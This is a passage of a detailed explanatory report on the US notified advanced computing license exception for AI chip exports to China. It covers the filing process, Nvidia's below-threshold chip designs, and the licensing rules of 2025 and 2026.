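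During this period Ridgeway could follow the notice in STELA, BIS's tracking system for license applications. Bad news could arrive at any time, because BIS was to tell the exporter within the 25 days if the sale needed a license. Good news had a fixed date. If Ridgeway had heard nothing, STELA would show one of two results on October 4: a confirmation number, or a statement that Ridgeway could not use NAC and had to apply for a license. Section 740.8 allowed BIS to report the status by other means, such as email or telephone, but did not promise an answer before day 25. (How long exporters actually waited is a separate question.)

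Under NAC, an exporter needed a confirmation before it could ship, whereas some notification systems let a sale go ahead once the deadline passes without an objection. The regulation did not explain what to do if STELA showed neither result on day 25. An exporter in that position would have had no number for its customs filing.

Three kinds of event stopped the clock:

- a lapse in government funding
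- a catastrophic event, such as extreme weather that disrupted government services
- a failure of the processing system lasting more than one day

If Congress had let funding lapse from October 1 to October 14, the count on Ridgeway's notice would have stopped at day 21 and resumed on October 15, moving day 25 to October 18. BIS could not pause the count to question Ridgeway or investigate Lanting, because neither reason was on the list. Officials who still had doubts on day 25 could clear the sale or make the exporter apply for a license.

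### From clearance to customs

Suppose BIS cleared the sale and STELA showed a confirmation number (the letter A followed by six digits). Ridgeway had Lanting's purchase order for 150 cards on file and prepared the first shipment on October 7.

US exporters report shipments electronically through the Automated Export System (AES). Ridgeway entered license code C67, the cards' control-list code and, in the license number field, the confirmation number from BIS. According to the Census Bureau's March 2024 notice, a filing that didn't follow these instructions would get a "fatal error," meaning that AES would send it back. If the cards had been .z items because of an encryption feature, Ridgeway would have entered the ordinary code, such as 5A992, and put ".z" at the start of the description. BIS required the AES filing for .z items even if the shipment was worth less than $2,500, the value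 below which exporters can often skip it.

Because the headquarters rule applied to Chinese-owned buyers anywhere, AES accepted C67 for every destination. It accepted C68 only for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Including D:5 is odd, because ACA covered transfers inside D:5 countries but no exports to them. An exporter who wrongly used C68 for a shipment to Chengdu would have had to enter only the letters "ACA," and nothing in the published settings would have made AES reject the filing. A company sending cards from Singapore to Chengdu needed clearance from BIS but made no US customs filing in which to report the number, because AES covers only shipments leaving the United States.

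BIS could still intervene after clearance and filing. It can suspend or revoke any license exception without notice to protect national security or foreign policy interests. It can also stop a shipment at any stage and order the return or unloading of goods already on their way.

### Later shipments and other sellers

Under section 740.8, Ridgeway could use one notice for repeat shipments of the same items to the same end user until the total reached the stated quantity or value. Each shipment still needed its own purchase order.

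Ridgeway shipped 150 cards in October and another 150 on December 9. It had then used 300 of its 400 cards and $2.4 million of its $3.2 million. If Lanting next ordered 130 cards, Ridgeway could send 100 at the old price but would need a new notice for the other 30. If the price rose to $9,000, the remaining $800,000 would cover only 88 cards, so Ridgeway would reach the value limit before the quantity limit.

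The figures could be estimates of future sales, so exporters had a reason to estimate high to avoid a second wait. But BIS also considered quantity, so a larger figure could make refusal more likely. Section 740.8 set no expiry date for a confirmation, so an exporter could in principle have used one for years, as long as the rules behind it stayed the same.

A confirmation covered only the company that had filed for it. If another American dealer offered Lanting the same L40s, it had to file its own notice and wait, even though BIS had just cleared the product and the buyer. BIS acknowledged in the FAQ that it would probably receive several notices for the same product. Requiring separate notices made some sense, because a second seller's cards would add to the number Lanting received. It also gave an advantage to the first seller to file, since a rival offering a lower price in October would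 have been about a month behind.

### How officials decided

In answer to a question in 2023, BIS said that eligible products were not assured of clearance. It would use the 25 days to review each notice for national security concerns as well as to check the product's specifications. The product, the size of the order, the buyer and the planned use could all raise concerns, and BIS would require a license application for any notice that did so.

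BIS did not say how it weighed the factors, and it gave no examples. In Ridgeway's case, the purpose and the type of buyer would presumably have helped. An order for 40,000 cards from a three-month-old company would have looked very different, even with the same chip and TPP. Exporters had little guidance for orders between those extremes. Morgan Lewis complained that the lack of a published chip list made it hard to plan future business, but it was even harder to predict how officials would view the buyer and the quantity.

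If BIS had refused the notice, Ridgeway could have continued only by applying for a license. How strictly BIS would have judged the application depended on its review policy. Officials weigh the facts with no fixed starting point under case-by-case review, whereas a presumption of denial means they start from refusal and the applicant has to persuade them to approve. Neither section 740.8 nor the FAQ states which policy applied after a refused notice.

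The best evidence points to case-by-case review in 2024, but it is indirect. It comes from the April 2024 change that exempted "less sensitive" chips from a presumption of denial. BIS's reason, as Export Compliance Daily reported it, concerned the items themselves, so it should apply equally to exporting them. But BIS put the exemption in section 744.6, which restricts what US persons may do abroad, rather than in the policy for exporting chips, so it does not guarantee Ridgeway case-by-case review.

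A company applying for a license after a refusal would have started at a disadvantage, because officials had already reviewed the same buyer, quantity and purpose and found a concern. Ridgeway could use its application to address that concern with more evidence or a smaller order. Whether it could do so successfully probably mattered more than the stated review policy.

For applications from January 2026, the outcome also depends on where the shipment starts. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased the policy for certain chips going to China and Macau. According to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), the eased policy covers exports from the United States that meet conditions such as independent testing in a US laboratory. Reexports of the same chips, exports from abroad and transfers within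 China or Macau still face a presumption of denial.

### How it differed from a license application

Filing a notification was nearly the same as applying for a license. Both used SNAP-R, with the same form and tracking system, and BIS's *Part 748*, the part of the EAR on applications, covers certain license exception notices as well as license applications. Filing a notification saved an exporter little paperwork, since BIS still asked for the parties, quantity, price and end use.

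The main benefit of notification was the deadline. Under part 750 of the EAR, the government has 90 calendar days to resolve a license application or refer it to the President. That count stops for several reasons, including pre-license checks, in which US officials abroad look into the buyer, and requests for assurances from a foreign government. The 25 days for a NAC notice had no such pauses, so Ridgeway could better predict when it would get an answer, but officials had less time to learn about a company in Chengdu that they might never have heard of.

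A license applicant had more protection against refusal than an exporter who filed a notice. Before BIS denies a license, it has to tell the applicant why and allow 20 days for a response. Section 740.8 did not require BIS to give reasons for refusing a notice, and it gave the exporter no chance to reply except by applying for a license.

BIS also had fewer choices when it answered a notice than when it decided a license application. It can attach conditions to a license, such as delivery reports or a ban on resale, but section 740.8 allowed it only to send a confirmation or direct the exporter to apply for a license. An official who was comfortable with Lanting's first 150 cards, but not with all 400, had to either clear the full quantity or tell Ridgeway to apply for a license.

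## How did chipmakers respond to the tier?

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, at first planned to sell products in every category of the new rules, including the notification tier. But it designed the data-center chips it later sold in China to fall just below the tier. In February 2024 it told investors that NAC had produced no approvals for Chinese customers. Much less is known about how its American rivals, AMD and Intel, responded.

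### Nvidia's plans in late 2023

Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2023), an investor filing dated the day BIS released the rule, listed the L40 and RTX 4090 as affected products alongside the A100 and H100. Nvidia did not mention that it could export the L40 and RTX 4090 to China after notifying BIS. It warned only that the government might not grant "any exceptions or licenses."

According to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023), the government told Nvidia on October 23 that some of the controls applied immediately instead of from mid-November. The order covered data-center products with a TPP of 4,800 or more, such as the A100, H100 and L40S. It did not cover the L40 or RTX 4090, so Nvidia did not need to give notice for them until November 17.

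Four days after that date, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, described the three levels of control to investors. MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Q3 2024 Earnings Call Transcript* quotes her calling the middle level a "streamlined prior notification process." She said Nvidia was working on data-center products for each category, including some that needed no advance notice. She also told an analyst that new products needing no license might arrive within months, but would add little revenue that quarter.

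Before NAC took effect, Nvidia already had chips that would need no notice. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, reported on November 9 that Nvidia had samples of three new products, the H20, L20 and L2, and would start mass production within a month. Nvidia could move this fast because it built them on dies it was already making. The designs therefore could not have been a response to refused notices, although Nvidia may have expected refusals.

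### The H20, L20 and L2

*GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)* (Chiao, 2023) lists the **H20** at 296 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second. Its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368, which is 32 below the 2,400 threshold. Its die has the same design as the H100's and covers 814 square millimeters, so its density is 2.91. The hardware news site Wccftech (2023) reported 2.9. Both figures are below the density limit of 3.2 for its TPP, so the H20 needed neither a license nor notice. If it had been 1.4 percent faster, the stricter limit of 1.6 would have applied and the chip would have been in the tier.

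For the **L20**, density was the tighter limit. Viperatech's retail listing, *Nvidia L20 Enterprise 48GB*, gives an 8-bit speed of 239 trillion operations a second, for a TPP of 1,912. The hardware database TechPowerUp lists its die area as 609 square millimeters, which makes the density 3.14. The L20 uses the same die design as the L40 and RTX 4090, with only 11,776 of its 18,432 general-purpose cores active. On a die of that size, a TPP of 1,949 would have put the L20 in the tier.

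The **L2** uses the L4's small die, which is about 295 square millimeters. A data-center chip on that die with a TPP of 1,600 would have a density of about 5.4, well inside the tier. To keep the L2 out of the tier, Nvidia therefore had to keep its TPP under 1,600, where the tier doesn't apply at any density. The L2 is usually listed at 193 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 1,544.

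These products are also evidence of which processing units count toward TPP. Viperatech lists the L20's 32-bit speed, which comes from its general-purpose cores, as 59.8 trillion operations a second. Multiplied by 32, that gives 1,914. If an exporter had to add this to the tensor-core figure, the L20 would have a TPP of 3,826 and a density of 6.28, and would need a license. Nvidia evidently counted only the highest figure, and BIS seems to have accepted this. When the government restricted the H20 in April 2025, it did so based on memory and interconnect bandwidth rather than a new reading of TPP.

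### The RTX 4090D

Nvidia did something similar with its top gaming card. The RTX 4090 has a TPP of 5,285, above the 4,800 line for chips not sold for data centers. In late December 2023 Nvidia released a version for China, the RTX 4090D, with the same die design and advertised peak clock speed but 114 active processor blocks instead of 128. Scaling the RTX 4090's TPP by the number of blocks gives 5,285 × 114 ÷ 128 = 4,707, about 2 percent below the line. At most two more blocks would have fitted under it.

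In theory, Nvidia could have kept selling the original card by filing notices, but the rules on end users and distributors made that impractical for retail sales. Nvidia's *2024 Annual Report* describes selling through board makers, distributors and other partners. It also warns that controls on more gaming products could disrupt the company's supply chain well beyond China, because Nvidia stores a substantial portion of its products in Hong Kong and distributes them from there. The chip rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. A card with a TPP of 4,707 could go through Hong Kong to a shop in Shanghai without anyone identifying its end user.

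The change lowered the card's TPP by 11 percent, but people who wanted a powerful chip for AI could still get one. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) cites reports that Chinese operators were running AI work on RTX 4090s. It also describes how a startup, Tiny Corp, released modified software in 2024 that let the cards exchange data directly, a feature Nvidia had reserved for its data-center products.

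The table compares the four products with the limits they stayed under. The last column shows how much performance Nvidia could have offered with the same die if it had been willing to file notices.

| Product | TPP | Density | Limit it stayed under | Margin | Highest TPP allowed with notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.91 | TPP of 2,400 | 1.3% | Just under 4,800 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.14 | Density of 3.2 | 1.9% | About 3,600 |
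| L2 | 1,544 | 5.23 | TPP of 1,600 | 3.5% | About 1,745 |
| RTX 4090D | 4,707 | 7.73 | TPP of 4,800 | 1.9% | No limit |

### What became of Nvidia's notices

Nvidia's February 2024 annual report contains the clearest company statement about NAC, a single sentence saying that the process "has not resulted in approvals" for exports to customers in China. Nvidia gave this as an example of a wider complaint that the government decided on requests in private, with no clear criteria and no way for a company to challenge the result.

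NAC had been in effect for about three months by then. A notice filed in the first week would have reached day 25 before Christmas, so if Nvidia filed promptly, the short time since NAC began can't explain the lack of approvals. The word "resulted" suggests that Nvidia had at least tried to use NAC, but the company did not name a product or a customer, or say how many notices it had filed. BIS may have told Nvidia to apply for licenses instead, or returned notices that broke the rules on parties. Nvidia may also have filed very few notices.

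The sentence comes from the part of the report where companies warn investors about risks, and Nvidia had reasons to describe the rules negatively, having publicly argued that they harmed American industry. But companies can be sued for making false statements of fact to investors, so the basic claim is probably reliable. It covers only Nvidia and China, up to February 2024. It does not show that BIS refused every notice from every seller, or that a small order like Ridgeway's would have failed.

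Nvidia also wrote that it was working on products that did not require a license "or advance notice before each shipment." It was treating notice as an obstacle separate from licensing. Two years later, the export-control warnings in its *2026 Annual Report* discussed licenses for the H20 and other chips at length but did not mention NAC.

### Sales below the tier

Sales of the new chips started slowly. According to Fortune (2024), Kress said in February 2024 that the government had not granted Nvidia a license to ship restricted chips to China, and that the company had begun sending products that did not need one. Nvidia's annual report describes these shipments as "small volumes." China provided a mid-single-digit percentage of the company's data-center revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2024. Before the rule, sales of the newly restricted products to China and the other affected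 destinations had provided 20 to 25 percent of data-center revenue, which would have been roughly $2.9 billion to $3.6 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2023.

Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended on April 27, 2025, about 12 percent of its data-center revenue for the quarter. All of those sales came before the new license requirement, which the government announced to the company on April 9. Nvidia could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20s. It gave no separate figures for the L20 or L2.

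Some of those purchases may have been stockpiling. Gupta and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Chinese companies bought ahead whenever they expected new restrictions, and that the H20 was already a likely target. Even so, the H20, which required no notice, brought in more revenue in about ten weeks than all the restricted products did in a typical quarter of 2023.

Those sales stopped when the US began requiring a license, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. In August 2026, Nvidia assumed no revenue from data-center computing products in China for the following quarter.

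Designing weaker chips for China also caused Nvidia legal trouble there. According to Nvidia's 2026 annual report, China's antitrust regulators issued a preliminary finding in September 2025 that selling degraded products in China unfairly discriminated against Chinese customers. They said this broke the terms on which China had approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a networking company. A notified chip closer to the license threshold would have been less degraded, but it would still have been a degraded product.

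### Was notice the reason?

For two of the four products, the amount of performance Nvidia gave up suggests that it designed them to fall outside the tier because giving notice was burdensome or its outcome uncertain. Using the H100's die, the company could have sold a chip with about twice the H20's TPP and still have needed only to give notice.

The L20 is an even better test because Nvidia already had the L40, which was eligible for NAC and had the same die design and 48 gigabytes of memory. Building a chip with a third less TPP would make little sense unless Nvidia expected trouble selling the L40 in China.

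The L2 is much weaker evidence. The tier allowed only about 13 percent more TPP on the L2's die, so even a slight dislike of paperwork would have been enough to keep Nvidia below the tier.

Customer demand is another possible explanation, because the H20 was attractive for reasons that TPP doesn't measure. It has 96 gigabytes of fast memory, compared with 80 on the usual H100. Patel and colleagues reported that one of the three new chips was over 20 percent faster than the H100 at running trained large language models. The chips were also useful for training. Gupta and colleagues point to Hunyuan-Large, a model that the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024 and said it had trained on H20s.

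This explains why customers bought the H20, but not why Nvidia stopped at a TPP of 2,368. The tier's limits did not cover memory, so a notified chip could have had the same memory and twice the arithmetic capacity. Strong memory did make the lower TPP less of a drawback, because a customer whose work depends mainly on how fast data arrives from memory would have paid little extra for arithmetic capacity it couldn't use.

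Prices support the same conclusion. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that Nvidia's later B300, which it could not export to China, offers 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar as the H20. Some of that gap is ordinary progress, since the B300 is newer. But the B300 has 23.6 times the H20's TPP, so its price was only four or five times as high. Nvidia was clearly not pricing the H20 by its TPP, and giving up half the possible TPP would have reduced revenue by much less than half.

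Nvidia may also have feared later rules. It had designed the A800 and H800 to comply with the 2022 rule, and BIS restricted both within about a year. In its 2024 annual report, it warned that new controls could restrict a product by the time it was ready for sale. A chip with half the TPP that triggers a license might have seemed safer than one close to that threshold. But the four products were only 1 to 4 percent below the existing limits, and a company mainly worried about tighter ones would probably have left more room. A small cut in the thresholds would have put all four in the tier.

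The burden of filing probably explains the gaming card but not the data-center chips. A cloud company ordering thousands of H20s is a single end user, and one notice could have covered a year of its purchases. The paperwork and the 25-day wait would have been trivial for an order of that size. The risk that BIS would refuse the export after Nvidia had committed to making the chips could have mattered more. Nvidia told investors that its production lead times had sometimes exceeded twelve months, and that it might place orders it could not cancel. Such a company would want to know before manufacturing the chips whether it could deliver them.

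### AMD and Intel

AMD also had an accelerator for the Chinese market, the MI308. In April 2025, Nvidia and AMD both told investors that they now needed licenses to export certain chips to China (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China*, 2025), and Fortune (2025) identified AMD's chip as the MI308.

The new license requirement of April 2025 implies that AMD could previously ship the MI308 without a license. The chip may have been below the tier, like the H20, or it may have been in the tier and BIS had cleared AMD's notices. The requirement doesn't show which, because it depended on bandwidth and not on TPP or density. A cleared notice for the MI308 would show that NAC could work for a large data-center product. Given Nvidia's experience, it seems more likely that AMD stayed below the tier too.

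In 2024, Intel planned two versions of its Gaudi 3 accelerator for China, the HL-328 and HL-388. It is unclear whether exporting either would have required notice.

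## How do later licensing rules for the H20, H200 and other chips affect the tier?

In April 2025 the US government began to restrict AI chips by memory speed as well as processing power. In January 2026 it became more willing to license chips far more powerful than any data-center chip in the notification tier. Both changes made the tier less important, although NAC remained in the regulations.

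### The H20 letter

Until April 9, 2025, Nvidia could ship the H20 to China without getting a license or notifying the government. That day, the government told the company it needed a license. Part 744 of the EAR lets BIS tell an individual company that a product needs a license because of a particular risk, without changing the published rules. The risk here was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

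Nvidia told investors that the requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its memory, is about 4,000 gigabytes a second (GB/s) for the H20.

The H20, which is below the tier, was now under stricter control than chips inside the tier. A dealer could still offer L40s to a Chinese company by filing a notice, but H20s needed a license. The L40 has 22 percent more TPP than the H20, but its memory bandwidth is only 864 GB/s.

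The H20 was outside entry 3A090, so Nvidia needed no license exception to export it. A general provision in part 740 lets BIS require a company to give notice before it uses any license exception, but that power did not apply to the H20. To bring the chip into the notification tier, BIS would have had to rewrite the control-list entry, whereas it could impose a license requirement by letter.

The government partly reversed course that summer. Nvidia said in July 2025 that officials had promised to grant H20 licenses. Officials began granting them in August and said they expected the government to receive 15 percent or more of the revenue from licensed sales. Sales hardly recovered, with Nvidia reporting about $50 million from the H20 in the quarter that ended in October 2025, compared with $4.6 billion in the quarter when the restriction began.

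### Did similar letters reach chips inside the tier?

No letter naming a chip in the tier is on public record. BIS does not publish these letters, so outsiders learn of them mainly from company filings and the press. The government's October 2023 order to Nvidia left out the L40 and RTX 4090. AMD's MI308 came under the same kind of requirement as the H20, but it is unclear whether it was in the tier.

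The best clue to the limits concerns Intel. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Intel had told Chinese customers it would need a license for any chip that reached one of three limits:

- memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s
- input/output bandwidth of 1,100 GB/s
- a total of 1,700 GB/s for the two together

The familiar chips in the tier are below all three limits. The A30 has memory bandwidth of 933 GB/s and the RTX 4090 1,008 GB/s, and neither has connections fast enough to bring the total to 1,700 GB/s. The RTX 5090, the gaming card that followed the RTX 4090, was also in the tier because its TPP is well above 4,800, but its memory bandwidth alone is 1,792 GB/s. If Nvidia's letter used the same limits and made no exception for gaming cards, exporting an RTX 5090 to China required a license, not just a notice.

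The letters also meant that Nvidia could no longer sell the more powerful version of the H20 just by giving notice. After April 2025 that chip would have needed a license, because it matched the H20's memory bandwidth and NAC can't override this kind of part 744 requirement. The data-center chips left in the tier had slower memory, which makes them less useful for running large AI models.

### The January 2026 rule

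On January 15, 2026, BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips far above the tier. The policy covers exports from the United States to users in China or Macau of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. BIS gave Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 performs about 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 15,832, and its memory bandwidth is 4,800 GB/s. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the limit.

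An applicant has to meet several conditions to get this treatment:

- **Supply.** The chip was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. Exports must not delay American orders, and making the chips for China must not use factory capacity that would otherwise serve American customers.
- **Volume.** Total shipments of the product to China and Macau can be no more than half of the number shipped to customers for use in the United States.
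- **Customer screening.** The buyer must check its own customers and prevent unauthorized remote use. The applicant must also list remote users who are in China, Russia or six other destinations, or whose ultimate parent is there.
- **Testing.** An independent laboratory must confirm the chip's specifications before each shipment leaves. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial interest in the sale. It can test a sample, which it chooses itself.

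The volume condition limits exports of a product to half the number of units the company ships to American customers, so a chip made only for China cannot qualify. For two years the rules had encouraged Nvidia to design weaker products for the Chinese market. The H20 is weak enough to pass both performance limits, but it would fail the volume condition unless Nvidia also sold it in quantity in the United States.

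The table compares the L40, which is in the tier, with the H200. The bottom two rows show how much more restricted H200 exports to China are.

| | L40 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,896 | 15,832 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 864 | 4,800 |
| Permission needed for a sale from the US to China | Confirmation after notice | License, with case-by-case review if the conditions are met |
| Government's time limit | 25 days | 90 days, with pauses |
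| Evidence of specifications | Datasheet | Independent test in a US laboratory |
| Limit on quantity | The quantity and value in the notice | Half of US shipments of the product |
| Shipment to China from a third country | Notice | License, with a presumption of denial |
| Sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany | Notice | License, with a presumption of denial |

The L40 still had the easier procedure. But the H200 offers about five and a half times as much processing power and memory bandwidth, so a Chinese company that could get H200s would have had little reason to build an AI data center with L40s. The tier's importance after January 2026 therefore depended on how many H200 licenses BIS granted and how many chips Chinese companies bought. BIS expected the policy to bring in about 100 more license applications a year. In August 2026 Nvidia was still forecasting no data-center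 computing revenue from China, so it evidently expected little from the new policy.

The January rule may have hurt exporters whose notices BIS refused. The amended policy sets maximum performance limits but no minimum, and BIS reviews "all other applications" to send items listed in section 742.6(a)(6)(iii) of the EAR to China or another D:5 destination under a presumption of denial. If those items include mid-range data-center chips, as the 2023 license requirement did, a small dealer such as Ridgeway would face a presumption of denial after a refused notice unless it met the conditions written for the H200. To meet them, Ridgeway could pay a laboratory to test some L40s, but as a dealer it may be unable to certify anything about Nvidia's use of factory capacity.

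### The Diffusion Rule and the foundry rule

A year earlier, two rules published within a day of each other had changed the controls around NAC. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the AI Diffusion Rule, came out on January 15, 2025, and extended the license requirement for 3A090.a items to the whole world. That category includes gaming cards with a TPP of 4,800 or more, so a supplier would have needed a license or an exception to sell RTX 4090s to a shop in Germany.

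A December 2025 version of the general restrictions in part 740 still lists NAC and ACA among the only exceptions that an exporter can use for AI chips going to D:1, D:4 or D:5 countries, or to companies with a parent in Macau or a D:5 country. Most of the others have narrow purposes, such as temporary exports, replacement parts and sales to the US government, so NAC was the relevant exception for an ordinary sale of L40s to a company in Chengdu.

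The foundry due-diligence rule of January 16, 2025 affected NAC more directly. BIS made factories presume that advanced logic chips were 3A090.a data-center chips, so a mid-range chip could fall outside the tier when the factory shipped it, even if it was in the tier when its designer sold it.

### The May 2026 guidance

In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. The part of the headquarters rule that covers 3A090.a chips had been moved into the Diffusion Rule, so exporters were unsure whether it still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it did, because it was older than the Diffusion Rule.

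Sellers had to keep applying for licenses "unless a license exception specified in § 740.2(a)(9)(ii) is available." That provision's closed list includes NAC and ACA, so BIS was confirming that sellers could still use NAC instead of a license for an eligible chip.

The effect depended on the chip. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Munich could buy RTX 4090s after its supplier gave notice, since these are ".a" items but not data-center chips, but it could not buy H200s that way. The doubt had never applied to L40s, which are ".b" items. BIS also said that, "until further notice," the guidance did not require legitimate data-center operators to stop using chips they already had.

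### The November 2026 rule

On November 19, 2026, BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule and added two controls, one on remote use of chips and the other on sales to five countries.

Remote use had been a large gap. A law firm's summary, Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), explains that BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over the cloud was not subject to the EAR. A Chinese company that wanted to own L40s had to wait while its supplier notified BIS, but it could rent H200s in a Malaysian data center without anyone giving notice. In a press release, BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau said it wanted to bring controls on remote access into line with those on physical shipments. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.)

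Under new section 744.24, a seller needs a license if it knows the chips will go into a data center that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, which would take the full capacity of 758 H200s, 2,271 RTX 4090s or 4,144 L40s. According to Morrison Foerster, the operator must count linked data centers together if they share work as a single system. BIS reviews applications case by case and exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

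The control also applies after a sale. If a data center bought its chips for local customers and later starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold, it needs a license. Data centers that were already doing so when the rule came out have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one. NAC required notice only before the original sale.

Some sales that NAC used to cover now probably need a license, because the new control is also in part 744. A notice is not enough for L40s going to a large data center in Malaysia that serves Chinese customers, unless BIS wrote an exemption for the new control into section 740.8.

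The same could be true inside China. BIS says the control applies to data centers "wherever located," but also that its target is overseas data centers that supply computing power remotely. If the broader wording applies, a Chinese cloud company could no longer use NAC to buy tier chips for a data center with more than 12 million TPP, however small the order. Lanting's 400 cards have a combined TPP of about 1.16 million, less than a tenth of the threshold, so a sale like Ridgeway's would not be affected if Lanting kept the cards in its own small facility.

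### Five more countries

BIS also began requiring licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries. Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, so an American cloud company can equip a data center in Malaysia without a license. The seller must report these exempt sales, according to Morrison Foerster.

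Whether ACA covers the five countries matters for gaming cards and mid-range chips. As of November 2024, Section 740.8 provided ACA for sales to D:1 and D:4 countries, and none of the five is in either group. If BIS left that wording alone, a dealer could ship RTX 4090s to a Vietnamese-owned company in Hanoi under ACA, without a license or notice, but would need a license to ship them to a Malaysian-owned company in Kuala Lumpur. The dealer would only have to give notice to ship them to a Chinese-owned company in Kuala Lumpur, because NAC covers Chinese-owned buyers wherever they are.

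BIS probably didn't want that result, so it may have extended ACA or written an equivalent exemption for weaker chips. But an exporter can't rely on BIS's probable intent. Without express wording, the safe assumption is that ACA does not cover the five countries and that the sale needs a license.

In a final rule published in July 2026, BIS moved the United Arab Emirates from country group D:4 to the less restricted group A:5. Under the structure of the 2023 rule, an Emirati-owned company in Dubai that had bought L40s under ACA would then no longer need an exception. A Chinese-owned company in Dubai would still fall under NAC, because the headquarters rule does not depend on the UAE's country group.

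### The tier's legal status in December 2026

NAC appears to be still in force, since neither BIS nor Morrison Foerster mentions repealing it along with the Diffusion Rule.

BIS amended part 740 in November 2026, so the wording of section 740.8 may have changed. The table is based on the assumption that BIS kept the 2024 text and added no new exemptions.

| Sale in December 2026 | Authorization |
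|---|---|
| 150 L40s to a small company in Chengdu for its own use | NAC, with notice |
| L40s to a Chinese-owned company in Munich for its own use, below 12 million TPP | NAC, with notice |
| L40s to a data center in Malaysia that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP | License |
| RTX 4090s to a Vietnamese-owned company in Hanoi | ACA, without notice |
| RTX 4090s to a Malaysian-owned company in Kuala Lumpur | License |
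| RTX 4090s to an American-owned company in Kuala Lumpur | Neither license nor notice, but the seller must report the sale |
| H200s to a company in Chengdu | License |

The interim final rule took effect immediately, but BIS can still revise it and is accepting comments until January 19, 2027.

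## What did notifications let officials see?

Before a sale under NAC, BIS learned the buyer, the end user, the type and number of chips, and their planned use. Officials could use this information to stop a particular shipment or to spot trends that called for new limits. There is little public evidence of how often they did either. The notices left out a large part of the Chinese market for AI chips and nearly everything that happened to a chip after it left the seller.

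### Who was buying which chips

The most relevant fields in a notification were the purchaser, end user, model, quantity and value. Because every exporter had to file separately, BIS could see a buyer's total orders across sellers. Suppose Lanting Imaging, the invented company in Chengdu, had bought 400 L40s from each of three dealers. Each dealer would have known only about its own 400, but BIS could have added the notices together and found 1,200 cards with a combined TPP of about 3.5 million.

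The same sum could also have been too high, because BIS let exporters file based on estimates. If Lanting had wanted 400 cards in total and asked three dealers for quotes, each dealer might have filed for 400 to avoid a later wait, and BIS would again have counted 1,200.

Customs filings could correct much of this for goods leaving the United States. Exporters entered BIS's confirmation number in AES, so officials could match each shipment to a notice. Ridgeway, Lanting's supplier in the earlier example, notified BIS of cards worth $3.2 million but had shipped only $2.4 million of them by December 2024. Officials who compared the two records could tell that a quarter of the order had not left. A seller shipping from Singapore made no AES filing, so BIS had only the estimate in the notice unless it asked the seller for more.

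License applicants had to give more exact information than exporters filing NAC notices. The rules that CustomsMobile listed in August 2026 required a purchase order with every license application for the more powerful chips, and BIS would generally limit the license to the quantity ordered. Applicants also had to state the total TPP of each item. Officials could calculate that total from a NAC notice, but only by using an estimated quantity.

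The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) at first had exporters use customs code C67 whether or not a sale required notice. A count of C67 shipments from before March 2024 could therefore include sales that BIS never reviewed, unless the count excludes those without a confirmation number.

### Stopping a particular sale

Officials deciding whether to stop a sale needed to know who would use the chips and for what. They could check a TPP figure against Nvidia's datasheet, but they had no similar way to check whether Lanting really analyzed medical scans. Unless they already knew the company or had time to look into it, they relied on Ridgeway's account, which was based largely on what Lanting had told it.

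The ban on distributors and the limit of one end user, both in BIS's filing guidance, made it harder to hide a buyer. An exporter could not name a wholesaler in Shenzhen and leave the final customer open, so officials had a specific company to check against their records. An exporter who knew the cards would go to someone else had to lie rather than stay vague, which would have made a later enforcement case simpler. But the rules offered little protection against a front company that posed as the end user and deceived the exporter as well.

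An exporter needed a confirmation number to complete a C67 filing, so a refusal stopped a shipment only if the exporter used that code. Officials could have looked for exporters who used the wrong code by searching AES for Chinese addresses under C68, the code for sales without notice.

### Spotting trends

Officials could have tracked changes in demand by comparing the model, TPP, density and quantity across many notices. For example, if cloud companies had begun to order thousands of RTX 4090s, BIS would have had a reason to reconsider its lighter treatment of gaming cards. The stated end uses could have helped officials tell whether buyers wanted mid-range chips for training AI models or for other uses, such as graphics.

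The notices covered only chips in the tier, so they gave the government no information about the H20, which it restricted in April 2025. The government based that restriction on memory and interconnect speed. Section 740.8 did not require exporters to state either one, although the datasheet they attached would usually have included memory speed.

A fall in the number of notices would have been especially hard to interpret, because Chinese companies might have lost interest in mid-range chips or switched to the H20. To find out which, officials would have needed information from outside the notification system, such as customs data on other products or Nvidia's reports to investors.

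### What is known about BIS's use of the notices

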